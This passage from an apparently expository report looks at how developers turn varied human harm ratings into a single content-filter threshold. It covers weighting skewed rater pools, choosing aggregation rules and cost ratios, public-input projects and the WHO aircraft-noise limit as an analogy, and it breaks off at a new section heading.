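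The main measure was *calibration*, the match between a model's predicted probability of "offensive" and the share of people who say so. If a model predicts 50% for a tweet that 60% of people find offensive, its error on that tweet is ten points. For offensive language, models trained on skewed labels were worse calibrated than models trained on representative labels, and the gap grew as the two types of rater differed more. With PAIR, calibration stayed close to that of the models trained on representative labels, however much the raters differed.

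The models' F1 scores hardly differed. F1 depends only on yes-or-no predictions, so it doesn't change when a prediction falls from 80% to 70%, even though that drop would matter to a developer whose limit was 75%. Anyone who checks only F1 or accuracy could therefore miss how a skewed pool has distorted a population-level limit.

For hate speech, PAIR did not help overall. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label, which only 16.7% of the ratings used, and to the design of their simulation. If none of the real raters called a tweet hateful, a 20-point shift raises type B's probability to 20% but leaves type A's at zero, because it can't go lower. Representative labels then average 10%, and the more skewed set averages 5%. The researchers measured calibration against the real raters' share, which is zero in this case, so the skewed labels look more accurate. This probably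 helps explain why the models trained on representative labels had the worst calibration of all for shifts of 10 to 20 points.

The problem largely disappears for ambiguous tweets, those that 40% to 60% of the real raters had flagged. When the researchers repeated the experiment with only these tweets, PAIR again corrected calibration for offensive language. For hate speech, the representative and corrected models appeared to do better than the skewed ones on both calibration and F1. These results are less certain because they rest on only 267 tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech, but a pool's makeup matters most for ambiguous tweets.

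The tweets and the original labels were real, but the researchers simulated the differences between groups. These differences ranged from ten to 60 points. The hate speech gap in STAR was nine points, so many real differences may be at or below the bottom of the simulated range, where PAIR has the least to correct. The researchers also weighted on the trait that caused the disagreement, which no developer can count on doing. PAIR's success shows that copying labels works if the developer knows the right trait, but not that age or ethnicity is that trait.

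### Weighting real ratings

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried weighting on real preferences from PRISM. They turned the ratings of 1,394 participants into 57,750 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply, and trained small Llama models on them. They designed a lottery to pick panels of 145 participants resembling US adults on seven traits, including religion and education. They trained one model on everyone's preferences, weighting each person by their chance of being picked, and another on the preferences of a single panel drawn by the lottery.

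GPT-5.2 then compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions about principles that roughly 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, barely above chance, while the model trained on the selected panel beat it 61.8% of the time. Sana and colleagues conclude that starting with a representative group of raters is better than correcting a skewed one afterward.

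The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Sana and colleagues prove that their weighted training has the same objective as the average over all the panels the lottery could pick, so better representation can't by itself explain why one panel did so much better. The panel supplied a tenth as many pairs, but every model trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model trained on each pair about 20 times and the weighted model only twice. When the researchers shortened the training to equalize how much the models changed, the models ranked in the same order and the gaps between them shrank slightly. Luck in the draw of that one panel could also have contributed. The experiment provides stronger evidence that weighting had little effect on these data than that a developer should discard 90% of its raters.

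The lynching-tree conversation shows how weighting can shift a safety label. Of the 104 raters, 59% called it unsafe. Based on the published percentages, that included 27 of the 49 Generation Z raters, 16 of the 28 millennials and 18 of the 27 older raters. Weighting the raters to match the age shares in the earlier audit raises the rate to 62% and cuts the effective sample size from 104 to 68.

Weighting by race moves the rate the other way. Suppose White people make up 60% of the target population and Black people 12%. Nine of the 25 White raters called the conversation unsafe, as did 16 of the 23 Black raters and 36 of the 56 others. The weighted rate is 48%, which changes the majority verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", but with an effective sample size of 61, the rate is too close to 50% to be sure of the majority. Black raters' share of the original pool was nearly twice their share of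 this population. Weighting removes that extra influence, so a developer who wants to keep it has to build it into the aggregation rule.

### People who rate and people who don't

Weighting assumes that the people in a stratum who rate resemble those who don't. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a poll that the magazine *Literary Digest* ran before the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine sent out ten million ballots, got back about 2.4 million, and predicted a decisive win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62% of the vote. The mailing lists left out many poorer voters, but later research suggests the larger problem was that people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply. If that was true in every age group and region, weighting by age and region would not have corrected the prediction. Likewise, if strict people in every stratum decline to rate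 violent images, neither weights nor quotas can make up for their absence.

*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) measured how much weighting reduces error. The Pew Research Center bought more than 30,000 interviews from three online panels and compared the answers with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. The unweighted answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average, and the best weighting reduced that only to about 6. Using 8,000 interviews instead of 2,000 improved the most effective procedure by just 0.2 points.

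Choosing good traits to weight on mattered more than using a sophisticated method. Adding political traits, such as party and ideology, to the usual demographics removed another 1.4 points of error on average, while no complicated method improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. Most of the gains were on subjects related to the added traits. The average error on questions about political engagement fell from 22.3 points to 10.6, but the political weights made estimates about personal finances slightly less accurate.

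For harm ratings, the best equivalent of party loyalty is probably a person's attitude to offensive speech. A developer can weight on that attitude if it asked raters a question taken from a national survey. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) warn in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* that nobody can know in advance which traits will matter, and that even left-handedness could.

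People within the same stratum can differ widely. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) divided a survey sample into fourteen groups and calculated each group's answers to eight questions with and without survey weights. The weighted and unweighted results differed by 2 points on average and by 13 at most. If the people within each group had been alike, the weights would have made almost no difference.

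Someone who controls which raters see which items can exploit these differences. For *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026), researchers used real ratings from DICES to simulate a project in which each person rates only a few conversations. They predicted from past ratings who would be strict about which subjects, then assigned raters so as to produce as many "unsafe" labels as possible. Every person's workload stayed the same, and so did the number of men and women per conversation. Small language models trained on the resulting labels flagged more new conversations than models trained on assignments that ignored past ratings:

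| Test | Raters | Demographic mix held fixed for each conversation | Change in share flagged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-only part, first split | 104 | gender | +63 points (48 to 77) |
| US-only part, second split | 104 | gender | +5 points (0 to 13) |
| Larger part, 144 training conversations | 144 | country and gender | +9 points (5 to 13) |
| Larger part, 432 training conversations | 144 | country and gender | +6 points (−3 to 14) |

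Weights based on those traits could not undo the effect, because they would be identical under both kinds of assignment. The experiment shows what a deliberate manipulator could do, and ordinary projects should see less distortion. But models trained on six assignments that ignored past ratings still disagreed with one another on 0.2% to 13% of decisions, depending on the test. Developers should assign raters to items at random and record who rated what.

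### Wrong population shares and empty strata

Weights are only as accurate as the population shares used to calculate them. In the running example, the item is over the 40% limit only if type B makes up more than a third of the population. If the true share is 30%, the correct flag rate is 39%, and weighting to an even split would block an item that should pass. Raters can also misreport their traits, which puts them in the wrong stratum.

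A developer can weight a pool using accurate population shares but choose the wrong population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed Americans who had used an AI assistant in the past month and weighted them to match the estimated makeup of the AI-using public. Weighting them to match all adults would have given extra influence to the users who most resembled non-users, without measuring what non-users think. If a developer's target is all adults, weighting a pool of chatbot users can't make it representative unless users and non-users with the same traits rate alike.

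A developer can't calculate a weight for an empty stratum. If the pool had no type B raters, type B's flag rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the population's rate could be anything from 15% to 65%. MRP can still produce a single number by assuming that the missing people follow patterns found in other groups. The developer should label that number as a prediction, because nobody from the missing group was asked.

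### How weights add noise

The fewer raters a stratum has, the more each of them counts. The table shows what happens to a pool of 100 raters as type B's share of the pool shrinks while its share of the population stays at half.

| Type B raters | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | ±10 points |
| 25 | 2 | 75 | ±11 points |
| 10 | 5 | 36 | ±16 points |
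| 5 | 10 | 19 | ±22 points |
| 2 | 25 | 8 | ±35 points |

In the last row, one type B rater who changes an answer moves the estimate by 25 points.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of public preferences in several countries, gave large weights to a few people with little education in India and South Africa, and the confidence intervals there widened noticeably. In India, preferences for safety and for government authority were statistically significant without weights but fell just short of significance with them. The weighted results are more cautious, but they depend heavily on a few people.

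A developer can cap the largest weights or merge small strata, as *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights* (2016) describes. Both reduce noise but bring back some of the original skew. If the developer capped the weights in the table's last row at 5, type B would make up only about 17% of the weighted pool. The developer should set the cap before anyone sees how it affects the decision, since they could otherwise choose one that gives a convenient answer.

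Noise can outweigh the benefit when a trait barely predicts ratings. If types A and B differed by only two points, weighting would move the estimate by half a point, but the effective sample size would still fall from 100 to 75. A common way to compare these effects is expected squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. For an item that about 40% of people flag, the weights in the running example add a variance of roughly

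0.24 × (1/75 − 1/100) = 0.0008,

which equals the square of a 2.8-point bias. The bias in this pool is a quarter of the gap between the groups, so weighting improves the estimate for one item only if the groups differ by more than about 11 points. In a pool of 1,000 with the same proportions, a gap of about four points is enough. A nine-point gap like the one in STAR would therefore justify weighting the larger pool but not the smaller one.

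Weighting can reduce both bias and variance if the traits used to set the weights strongly predict who takes part and how they answer. Little and Vartivarian showed this in 2005, as summarized in *Sample Design and Cross-sectional Weights for the Brazilian PCSVDF-Mulher Study* (2023). Developers can't expect this benefit from weighting on ordinary demographics, which predict harm ratings weakly.

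### When to reweight and when to recruit again

A weighted flag rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates in the pool. If no rater recognizes a phrase as a caste insult, every group's rate is 0%, and so is the weighted rate. Weighting also can't reveal harms the red team never looked for or correct a badly worded question. A developer who suspects that relevant knowledge is missing should recruit people who know the subject, even if the pool matches the population on every recorded trait.

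Reweighting is reasonable if every important stratum has about 25 raters or more and the groups' ratings differ enough to justify the added noise. The developer should then calculate the margin of error from the effective sample size. If the whole confidence interval lies on one side of the limit, the existing ratings can support a decision. The developer should publish both the weighted and unweighted rates so readers can see how much the weighting changes the result.

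If the interval includes the limit, or an important stratum has very few raters, the developer should recruit more raters, mainly from the underrepresented groups. In the running example, the interval from 34% to 56% includes the 40% limit. Adding 50 type A raters would raise the effective sample size only from 75 to 83, while adding 50 type B raters would double it to 150. The margin of error would still be eight points. To establish that a true rate of 45% is above the limit, the developer would need roughly 190 raters of each type. Because the two groups would then be equal in size, the developer would no longer need the weights.

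## Turning a spread of tolerances into one limit

Even in a perfectly representative pool, some people would block an item that others would allow. A filter has to do one or the other, so the developer needs an aggregation rule, and collecting more ratings won't show which rule to use.

Suppose a population has three groups, and the developer knows exactly what share of each would flag a certain item.

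| Group | Share of the population | Share who flag the item |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 30% |
| Y | 25% | 45% |
| Z | 15% | 70% |

The flag rate for the whole population is

0.60 × 30% + 0.25 × 45% + 0.15 × 70% = 39.75%.

Four reasonable rules give different decisions:

| Rule | Relevant figure | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Block if most people flag the item | 39.75% | allow |
| Block if at least a third of people flag it | 39.75% | block |
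| Average the three groups' rates equally, and block if the result is over half | 48.3% | allow |
| Block if most members of any group flag it | 70%, in group Z | block |

A developer could describe any of these decisions as the public's judgment, so the choice of rule needs its own defense.

### Majority rule and lower cutoffs

Majority rule counts everyone equally and leaves the fewest people on the losing side. Allowing the item overrides the wishes of about 40% of the population, while blocking it would override the wishes of 60%.

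But even if every member of Z flagged the item, the population's rate would rise only to 44.25%, so Z could be outvoted every time. In a legislature, a minority can trade its votes on other subjects for support on the one it cares about most, but raters judge items one at a time and can't bargain. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that governments protect minorities with measures such as a second legislative chamber, while AI developers usually take a majority vote without examining whom it overrules.

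A defender of majority rule can answer that groups rarely vote as blocs. For example, 30% of Z would allow this item. Majority rule is also easy to defend for the many items that target nobody, such as those with swearing or gore, because the people who lose on one item may well win on the next. It is much harder to defend for insults aimed at a group too small to outvote everyone else.

A lower cutoff, such as one-third, protects any large minority without requiring the developer to sort people into groups. It makes sense if being exposed to something harmful is worse than being refused something acceptable. But the lower the cutoff, the more the least tolerant people can restrict everyone else. At the extreme, a single flag blocks an item. If 1% of people would flag it, a panel of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of 1,000 almost certainly includes one,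 so the limit would get stricter as the developer hired more raters.

The developer can fix that last problem by stating the cutoff as a share of people instead of a number of flags. It can also reserve low cutoffs for severe harms, where a minority's objection is more likely to justify restricting everyone else. Someone refused a cruel joke can usually ask for a milder one.

### Counting groups instead of people

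Giving each group equal weight stops X from deciding every question because it is the largest. It also makes each member of Z count four times as much as each member of X, and the result depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer split Z in two, and 70% of each half flagged the item, the average across the four groups would be 53.75%, and the developer would now block the item even though no rater had changed an answer.

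The argument for blocking whatever most members of any group flag is stronger, because no group then has to accept material that most of its members find harmful. But every group the developer adds gets a veto, and some vetoes will come from chance. DIVE has 30 groups, each represented by a panel of 25 raters. If 30% of every group would flag an item, any one panel has less than a 2% chance of producing a majority of flags, but the chance that at least one of the 30 panels does so is 41%.

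As precautions, the developer can fix the list of groups before collecting any ratings and require a group's majority to be larger than sampling error could explain. With 25 raters, a 70% flag rate in group Z has a 95% interval of about 52% to 88%, so Z's objection would narrowly pass that test.

### Giving the targeted group more say

A developer can instead give a group extra weight only when an item is about that group. Z's members have a special claim if the item mocks them, but not if it mocks Y. The extra weight may have to be large. For a weighted majority to block the item that mocks Z, each Z member's vote would have to count about 4.4 times, which would give the group 44% of the vote.

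The developer also has to decide who speaks for Z. Activists may be stricter than the people they represent, and community leaders may be more lenient. A random sample of members is a better guide because it preserves their disagreements. But a sample doesn't help when one item affects two groups in opposite ways. A sermon against homosexuality may hurt gay people, while a refusal to quote it may offend believers. Somebody has to judge between the two claims and should explain the judgment publicly.

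Gordon and colleagues built a system that makes such choices explicit. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, usually of twelve people. It might have six men and six women, split evenly among four racial groups. The system picks matching people from those who rated the training data, predicts how each would score a new item, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries and uses the median result. It can also search for the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the decision.

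The jury can vary with the item. In the worked example, the developer might draw six jurors from the general population and six from Z whenever an item is about Z. On average, about 55% of the jurors would flag this item. But with jurors picked at random, only 52% of juries would have a majority for blocking it, while 22% would tie and 25% would have a majority for allowing it. A developer who published only the verdict would hide how close the vote was.

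Gordon and colleagues trained the jury system on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual people's scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that gives each comment a single score. The ordinary model was least accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12. The jury system's error for them was 0.65, close to its error for everyone else. A version given people's groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning individual rating habits.

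The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed sixteen of those juries. Ten moderators said they had favored groups that the sample comments targeted. On average, the juries had 2.9 times as large a share of non-White people as the training data did. They reversed 13.6% of the decisions that an ordinary classifier made, mainly on comments that had divided the original raters more than usual. However, the jury system was a different and more accurate model than the classifier, so some reversals may have come from its accuracy and not from who sat on the juries. Running the jury system with the training data's original mix of people would have separated the two effects.

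Averaging the jurors' scores is also a choice, though a less visible one. In the moderators' study, a comment counted as toxic if the jury's average score was at least 1, or "slightly toxic", so three jurors who gave a comment 4 could outweigh nine who gave it 0. Averaging gives more weight to strong objections, but also to people who exaggerate.

### Different limits for different people

If people's tolerances differ, the developer could set a limit for each person instead of a single limit for everyone. Li and colleagues found that AI models predicted people's harm ratings significantly better when adapted to each person's judgments. The developer has little reason to apply anyone else's tolerance to a gruesome story that only the person who asked for it will read.

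But people share what a chatbot produces. Someone with a lenient setting can make a degrading picture of a member of Z and send it to that person, whose own strict setting offers no protection. Regional limits have the same weakness, because messages cross borders. They also don't solve the problem of permanent minorities, since every region has groups that can be outvoted.

A developer can partly answer this objection by letting limits vary only for harms to the person asking and keeping a common limit for material that could hurt others. The developer can't always tell who will see a reply, though. A user might keep a joke about their own ethnicity private or forward it to a coworker. When the developer is unsure, the common limit is safer for people who never chose a setting.

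### What a missed harm costs, and what a wrong block costs

The choice between majority rule and a lower cutoff depends partly on costs. Suppose allowing an item hurts everyone who objects to it equally, and blocking it costs everyone else an equal amount. If the harm to one objector is *r* times the cost to one other person, blocking does less damage overall when

flag rate > 1 / (1 + *r*).

| How bad a missed harm is, compared with a wrong block (*r*) | Block when the flag rate is above |
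|---|---|
| Half as bad | 67% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 33% |
| Four times as bad | 20% |
| Nine times as bad | 10% |

Majority rule therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad, and the one-third rule treats a missed harm as twice as bad. For the worked item, blocking is the better choice if *r* is above about 1.5. If the 39.75% came from a random sample of 100 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 49%, which would put the break-even *r* anywhere from 2.3 down to 1.0. A developer who considers a missed harm three times as bad as a wrong block can therefore block the item, but one who puts the ratio at 1.5 needs more raters.

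Real consequences are less uniform. One of the prompts that most divided Li and colleagues' raters was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm cases. Refusing could deprive a nurse or a researcher of useful information, while answering could help someone get hurt. The chance that an answer contributes to an injury matters most here, and a flag rate doesn't measure it.

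The same formula works if the developer replaces the flag rate with a specialist's estimate of the chance that an answer would contribute to harm. If one answer in 1,000 would contribute to an injury, blocking is justified only if the injury is more than 999 times as bad as refusing a legitimate request, as a serious injury may well be.

The limit should therefore be stricter for severe and irreversible harms and more lenient for material that people need for their health or work. The developer should set the cost ratio for each kind of harm before seeing which items it would block.

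### What companies have asked the public

AI companies have begun to ask the public how their models should behave, but they have mostly kept the aggregation rule to themselves. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts on contested subjects. To compare their preferences with its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behavior, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies by those rules. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

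OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes and sent them to internal review. It adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not set a level of participant support that would commit it to making a change. The reviewers also considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as whether a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation. That is a fair reason for a company to keep the final say, but it means the resulting rules reflect OpenAI's judgment, informed by the public's, rather than a population-level limit.

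OpenAI acknowledges several other weaknesses. Participants had to read English, and they judged replies without weighing one principle against another. The project focused on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, although disagreement is the reason an aggregation rule is needed. OpenAI also didn't check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

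Two other exercises covered broader questions and did not measure a harm threshold. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a November 2025 project in which 503 people in India and the United States discussed how AI agents should be used. Partners included Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. The sample was large, but everyone in it had already chosen the product.

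In these projects, companies helped choose the questions and were free to decide what to do with the answers. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The paper is about how fast AI should develop, but an independent body could also choose the rule for combining judgments of harm, and it would have less reason to favor a rule that suits the company.

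### How aircraft noise got a limit of 45 decibels

Public health experts have already turned a spread of tolerances into a number. WHO Europe's *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018) recommend keeping average aircraft noise below 45 decibels. The average covers a year and adds 5 decibels to evening noise and 10 to night noise, because people are more sensitive then.

The evidence came from surveys in which people living near airports rated how much the noise annoyed them. Researchers counted answers in roughly the top quarter of the scale as "highly annoyed", then fitted a curve showing what percentage of residents were highly annoyed at each noise level. The curve rises gradually, so it has no natural point for a limit. Experts convened by WHO Europe decided that no more than 10% of people should be highly annoyed. The curve reaches 10% at about 45 decibels.

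The experts also set benchmarks for other kinds of harm. They took into account each harm's *disability weight*, a rating of how disabling it is, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| Harm | Disability weight | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.405 | 5% increase in relative risk |
| High blood pressure | 0.117 | 10% increase in relative risk |
| Severely disturbed sleep | 0.07 | 3% of people |
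| Permanent hearing damage | 0.015 | no increase in risk |
| High annoyance | 0.02 | 10% of people |
| Delayed reading in children | 0.006 | one month |

For each source of noise, the experts worked out the level at which each priority harm reached its benchmark, then recommended the lowest of those levels. A single harm could therefore set the limit, just as a single group can when a majority within any group is enough to block an item.

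The experts set the benchmarks by their own judgment rather than deriving them from the surveys. They first considered 5% for disturbed sleep but lowered it to 3% because they thought 5% would leave too many people affected. They discussed cutting the benchmark for heart disease from 5% to 1% but kept it at 5%. Their recommended limits didn't always meet these benchmarks. *WHO guidelines for aircraft noise* (Peeters and Kemper, 2022), a summary of the debate for the Dutch government, notes that about 11% of people report severely disturbed sleep at the recommended night limit of 40 decibels. The experts didn't set a lower limit because they thought calculations of noise below that level were too inaccurate.

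The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the data. According to AEF, a British group that campaigns on the environmental effects of aviation, 26.7% of people are highly annoyed at 55 decibels. A benchmark of about 27% would have raised the limit by 10 decibels with no change to the surveys. By the cost formula, a 10% benchmark makes sense only if leaving one resident highly annoyed is about nine times as bad as what each other resident would lose from quieter skies. Peeters and Kemper found that WHO Europe's experts relied on limited judgments about costs, not a thorough analysis. An airport trade association estimated that Frankfurt would have to cut its flights by 98% to meet the recommended limit. The association has an obvious interest in a high figure, but its objection shows why governments would have to weigh other costs before making the recommendation law.

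### Which neighbors should count

The aircraft curve combined 12 surveys of 17,094 people. Gjestland (2018), in *A Systematic Review of the Basis for WHO's New Recommendation*, argued that these people were unusually easy to annoy. Six of the surveys included only people aged 45 to 70. The Athens survey took place just two years after the airport opened, and people living near Amsterdam's airport made up 40% of all respondents. Gjestland assembled 18 surveys, six of them from the original set, and found that annoyance reached 10% at 53.4 decibels. Because decibels are logarithmic, moving the limit from 45 to 53.4 would allow almost seven times as many identical flights.

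In *Comment on Gjestland, T. A Systematic Review of the Basis*, Guski, Schreckenberg and colleagues (2019) defended the original analysis, which some of them had carried out. They showed that removing the weights for survey size made no relevant difference below 50 decibels, so Amsterdam's large sample can't explain the 45-decibel limit. They also cited newer studies in which age had little or no effect on annoyance. By Gjestland's own estimate, annoyance rates are only about five percentage points higher in samples without younger adults, so six such surveys out of 12 would raise the combined rate by roughly 2.5 points at most.

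Gjestland changed both the surveys and the method of analysis. Gjestland's method assumes that the curve has the same shape at every airport and only shifts toward quieter or louder levels. Guski and colleagues reject that assumption because the curves in their own data had many shapes. Gjestland's published averages imply that this method would put the 10% point for the original 12 surveys at about 48.8 decibels. The choice of surveys therefore accounts for roughly 4.6 of the 8.4 decibels in dispute, and the method for the rest.

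A more serious criticism concerns airports that have recently expanded or rerouted their flights. People near them are as annoyed as people elsewhere would be by noise 6 to 9 decibels louder. They made up 63% of the respondents by Guski and colleagues' count and 83% by Gjestland's. Gjestland considers many of them atypical, but Guski and colleagues reply that nobody has agreed on what a typical airport neighbor is. This is a disagreement about the target population, so better statistics can't settle it. A family whose quiet street now lies under a flight path may be unusual, but a noise limit might be meant to protect families like that too.

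In *Reply to Guski, Schreckenberg, Schuemer, Brink and Stansfeld*, Gjestland (2019) raised a new complaint about the survey around London's Heathrow airport. A group that campaigns against the airport's noise had urged its members to take part, and told those who had not been invited to contact the researchers. Developers should expect similar campaigns if anyone can join a rater pool that sets a public limit.

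The final recommendation leaves out much of this uncertainty. At noise levels between 50 and 60 decibels, the share of highly annoyed people ranged from about 5% to 70% across the surveys. Peeters and Kemper note that the curve has no confidence interval, and that critics object to a "strong" recommendation based on evidence of "moderate" quality. WHO Europe's rules allow that combination, but its guidelines advise using local data where possible. Local reactions can also change. *How Does a Community Respond to Changes in Aircraft Noise?* reports from two surveys in Ho Chi Minh City that residents were less annoyed in 2019 than in 2008, despite 3.3 times as many flights, and less annoyed than the WHO curve predicts. But their sleep was slightly worse at the same noise level, so lower annoyance didn't mean the noise had become harmless.

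### What makes a limit defensible

Gjestland could challenge the noise limit in such detail because outsiders could see the surveys, the benchmark and the reasoning behind it. An AI developer should publish enough for critics to do the same with a harm threshold.

The developer should name the population precisely enough to settle disputes like the one over airport neighbors. It should also state the full aggregation rule: the cutoff, the groups, any extra weight for targeted groups, and the cost ratio that justifies the cutoff. These choices are much more credible if it publishes them before collecting ratings.

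The developer should publish the uncertainty in a way that shows whether the data can support the decision. Under the one-third rule, a random sample of 100 people is too small to decide the worked item, because the interval from 30% to 49% includes the cutoff. A sample of 1,000 would narrow the interval to about 37% to 43%, which is above the cutoff. The developer should also report how the result changes under other reasonable methods, since the noise limit moved by almost 4 decibels when only the method changed. Items that the data still can't decide need a default, such as blocking them if the possible harm is severe and allowing them if it is mild.

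People who disagree with the limit also need a way to contest it. Gordon and colleagues suggest that developers publish the makeup of their juries and let people challenge it, much as American lawyers can object when the other side removes jurors for improper reasons. They also recommend a public version of the system where anyone can try a different jury. They warn that a company could otherwise use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions. OpenAI has released the data from its public-input project, so outsiders can look for groups whose preferences it overlooked.

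But a challenge achieves little if nobody has to answer it. The developer should promise a response by a stated date, let someone outside the company decide serious disputes, and regularly remeasure the public's tolerance. A member of group Z who objects to an item should be able to learn how many others in the group flagged it, which rule allowed it anyway, and what evidence would change the decision.

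## Building the limit into a model and checking that it holds

Once a developer has chosen a population and an aggregation rule, it has decisions only for the items people rated, but the product has to apply the same limit to millions of replies nobody rated. A filter, chatbot or model judge can easily end up applying a different limit from the one the developer chose, so the developer has to test the finished system against people's ratings.

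### How the raters' line gets into a model

Developers can build in the limit most directly by training a classifier on the labels. Preference training is less direct because nobody states a limit. Raters compare or score a chatbot's replies, and the training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. If most raters prefer a refusal to a cruel joke, the model will refuse more often, but developers can't tell from the data whether the raters found the joke unacceptable or just worse than the refusal.

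A model judge gets its limit from a written policy, from rated examples, or from both. The judge in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, for instance, looks up rated examples for each new item.

A few raters' habits can enter a model through the way prompts are assigned. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used existing models to find hard-to-classify prompts for training a safety classifier, those with average predicted probabilities between 0.35 and 0.65. The range was divided into six equal bands, and six university students aged about 20 to 25 each labeled roughly 320 prompts from one band, so apparently only one person judged each prompt. If the student with the lowest band was strict and the student with the highest was lenient, the classifier would learn from their labels that the milder prompts were the more harmful ones. All six students first labeled 30 shared prompts, which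 may have brought their standards closer together. Assigning prompts at random would have kept any one student's strictness from affecting a whole band.

Majority labels cause a different problem, because they erase the disagreement that other aggregation rules need. Under a majority vote, the item that 39.75% of the population would flag is labeled "harmless", just like an item that nobody would flag. A classifier trained on such labels predicts the chance that a majority of raters would flag an item, not the share of people who would. If three people rate each training item and the classifier predicts their majority perfectly, its score is the chance that at least two of the three would flag the item. That score reaches one-third only when about 39% of people would flag the item. A developer who sets the cutoff at one-third, intending to block whatever a third of people would flag, will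 let through items that 34% to 38% would flag. Hiring more raters makes the mismatch worse. With 25 raters per item, the score doesn't reach one-third until about 46% of people would flag the item, so the 39.75% item passes too. Training on the share of raters who flagged each item avoids this problem.

### Classifiers trained on different people

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) tested whether changing the raters changes the classifier. They used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten people. For each comment, they randomly drew ten ratings from the men who had rated it, from the women, or from a balanced mix, sometimes drawing the same person's rating more than once. They trained ten simple classifiers on each kind of data and measured what share of the toxic comments each one caught.

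| Classifier trained on | Hit rate on men's labels | Hit rate on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Women's ratings | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Switching the training data from men's ratings to women's changed the hit rate by one point. Switching the labels used for the test changed it by four. Both kinds of classifier missed more of what women found toxic. (Binns and colleagues describe the result as more false positives for women, but the classifiers had similar true-negative rates for both sexes, so the extra errors must be misses.)

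The gap may come mostly from how few women rated each comment, rather than from women's standards. Only 29% of the workers said they were women, compared with 56% who said they were men, so a typical comment had about three women's ratings. Ten draws from three people repeat the same few opinions, which makes the women's averages noisier and harder for any classifier to match. Women also rated the comments as slightly less toxic than men did, the opposite of the pattern in DIVE. The experiment shows that a classifier's measured accuracy depends on whose ratings it is scored against, but it can't show how far men's and women's thresholds differ.

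Five years later, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited separate pools instead of dividing an existing one. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. A third came from a search for mentions of African Americans and another third from a search for mentions of LGBTQ people.

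The control pool left out both groups, and everyone in the study was between 18 and 35, so the pool wasn't a sample of the general public. All the raters had passed a screening test with set answers, which may have removed people with unusual thresholds. Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test to limit this problem.

Overall, the pools rated comments similarly. The odds that a control rater would call a comment toxic were 0.96 times those for an LGBTQ rater and didn't differ significantly from those for an African American rater. The largest differences were on threats, where the ratios were 0.82 and 0.71. But on about 12% of the comments, a specialized pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least a full point on a four-point scale. These disagreements went in both directions, so they nearly canceled out in the totals. About 71% of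 the disputed comments mentioned an identity group, compared with half of those on which the pools' averages were identical. With only five raters per pool, chance could produce many such gaps, and comments about identity may also divide people within each pool.

The researchers then trained a language model on each pool's ratings. They used three existing sets of labels to measure the chance that each model would score a comment labeled toxic above one labeled harmless.

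| Test set | Control | LGBTQ | African American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a hate speech test | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ pool's model ranked first on two of the three tests and last on the third, so which model is best again depends on who labeled the test comments. This measure also ignores the cutoff. A model that scored every comment higher but kept them in the same order would get an identical result, although it would block far more comments at the same cutoff.

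Scores for individual comments show more clearly how the pools' limits differed. One comment, which supported LGBTQ people and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin, scored 0.52 for toxicity with the control pool's model and 0.12 with the LGBTQ pool's. Another comment asked how gay people show a failure to love God by doing what is natural to them. It scored 0.39 with the control pool's model and 0.73 with the LGBTQ pool's. At a cutoff of 0.5, the two models would reach opposite decisions on both comments. Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from those with the largest gaps, so they can't be used to estimate how often such disagreements occur.

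### Keeping the disagreement in the training data

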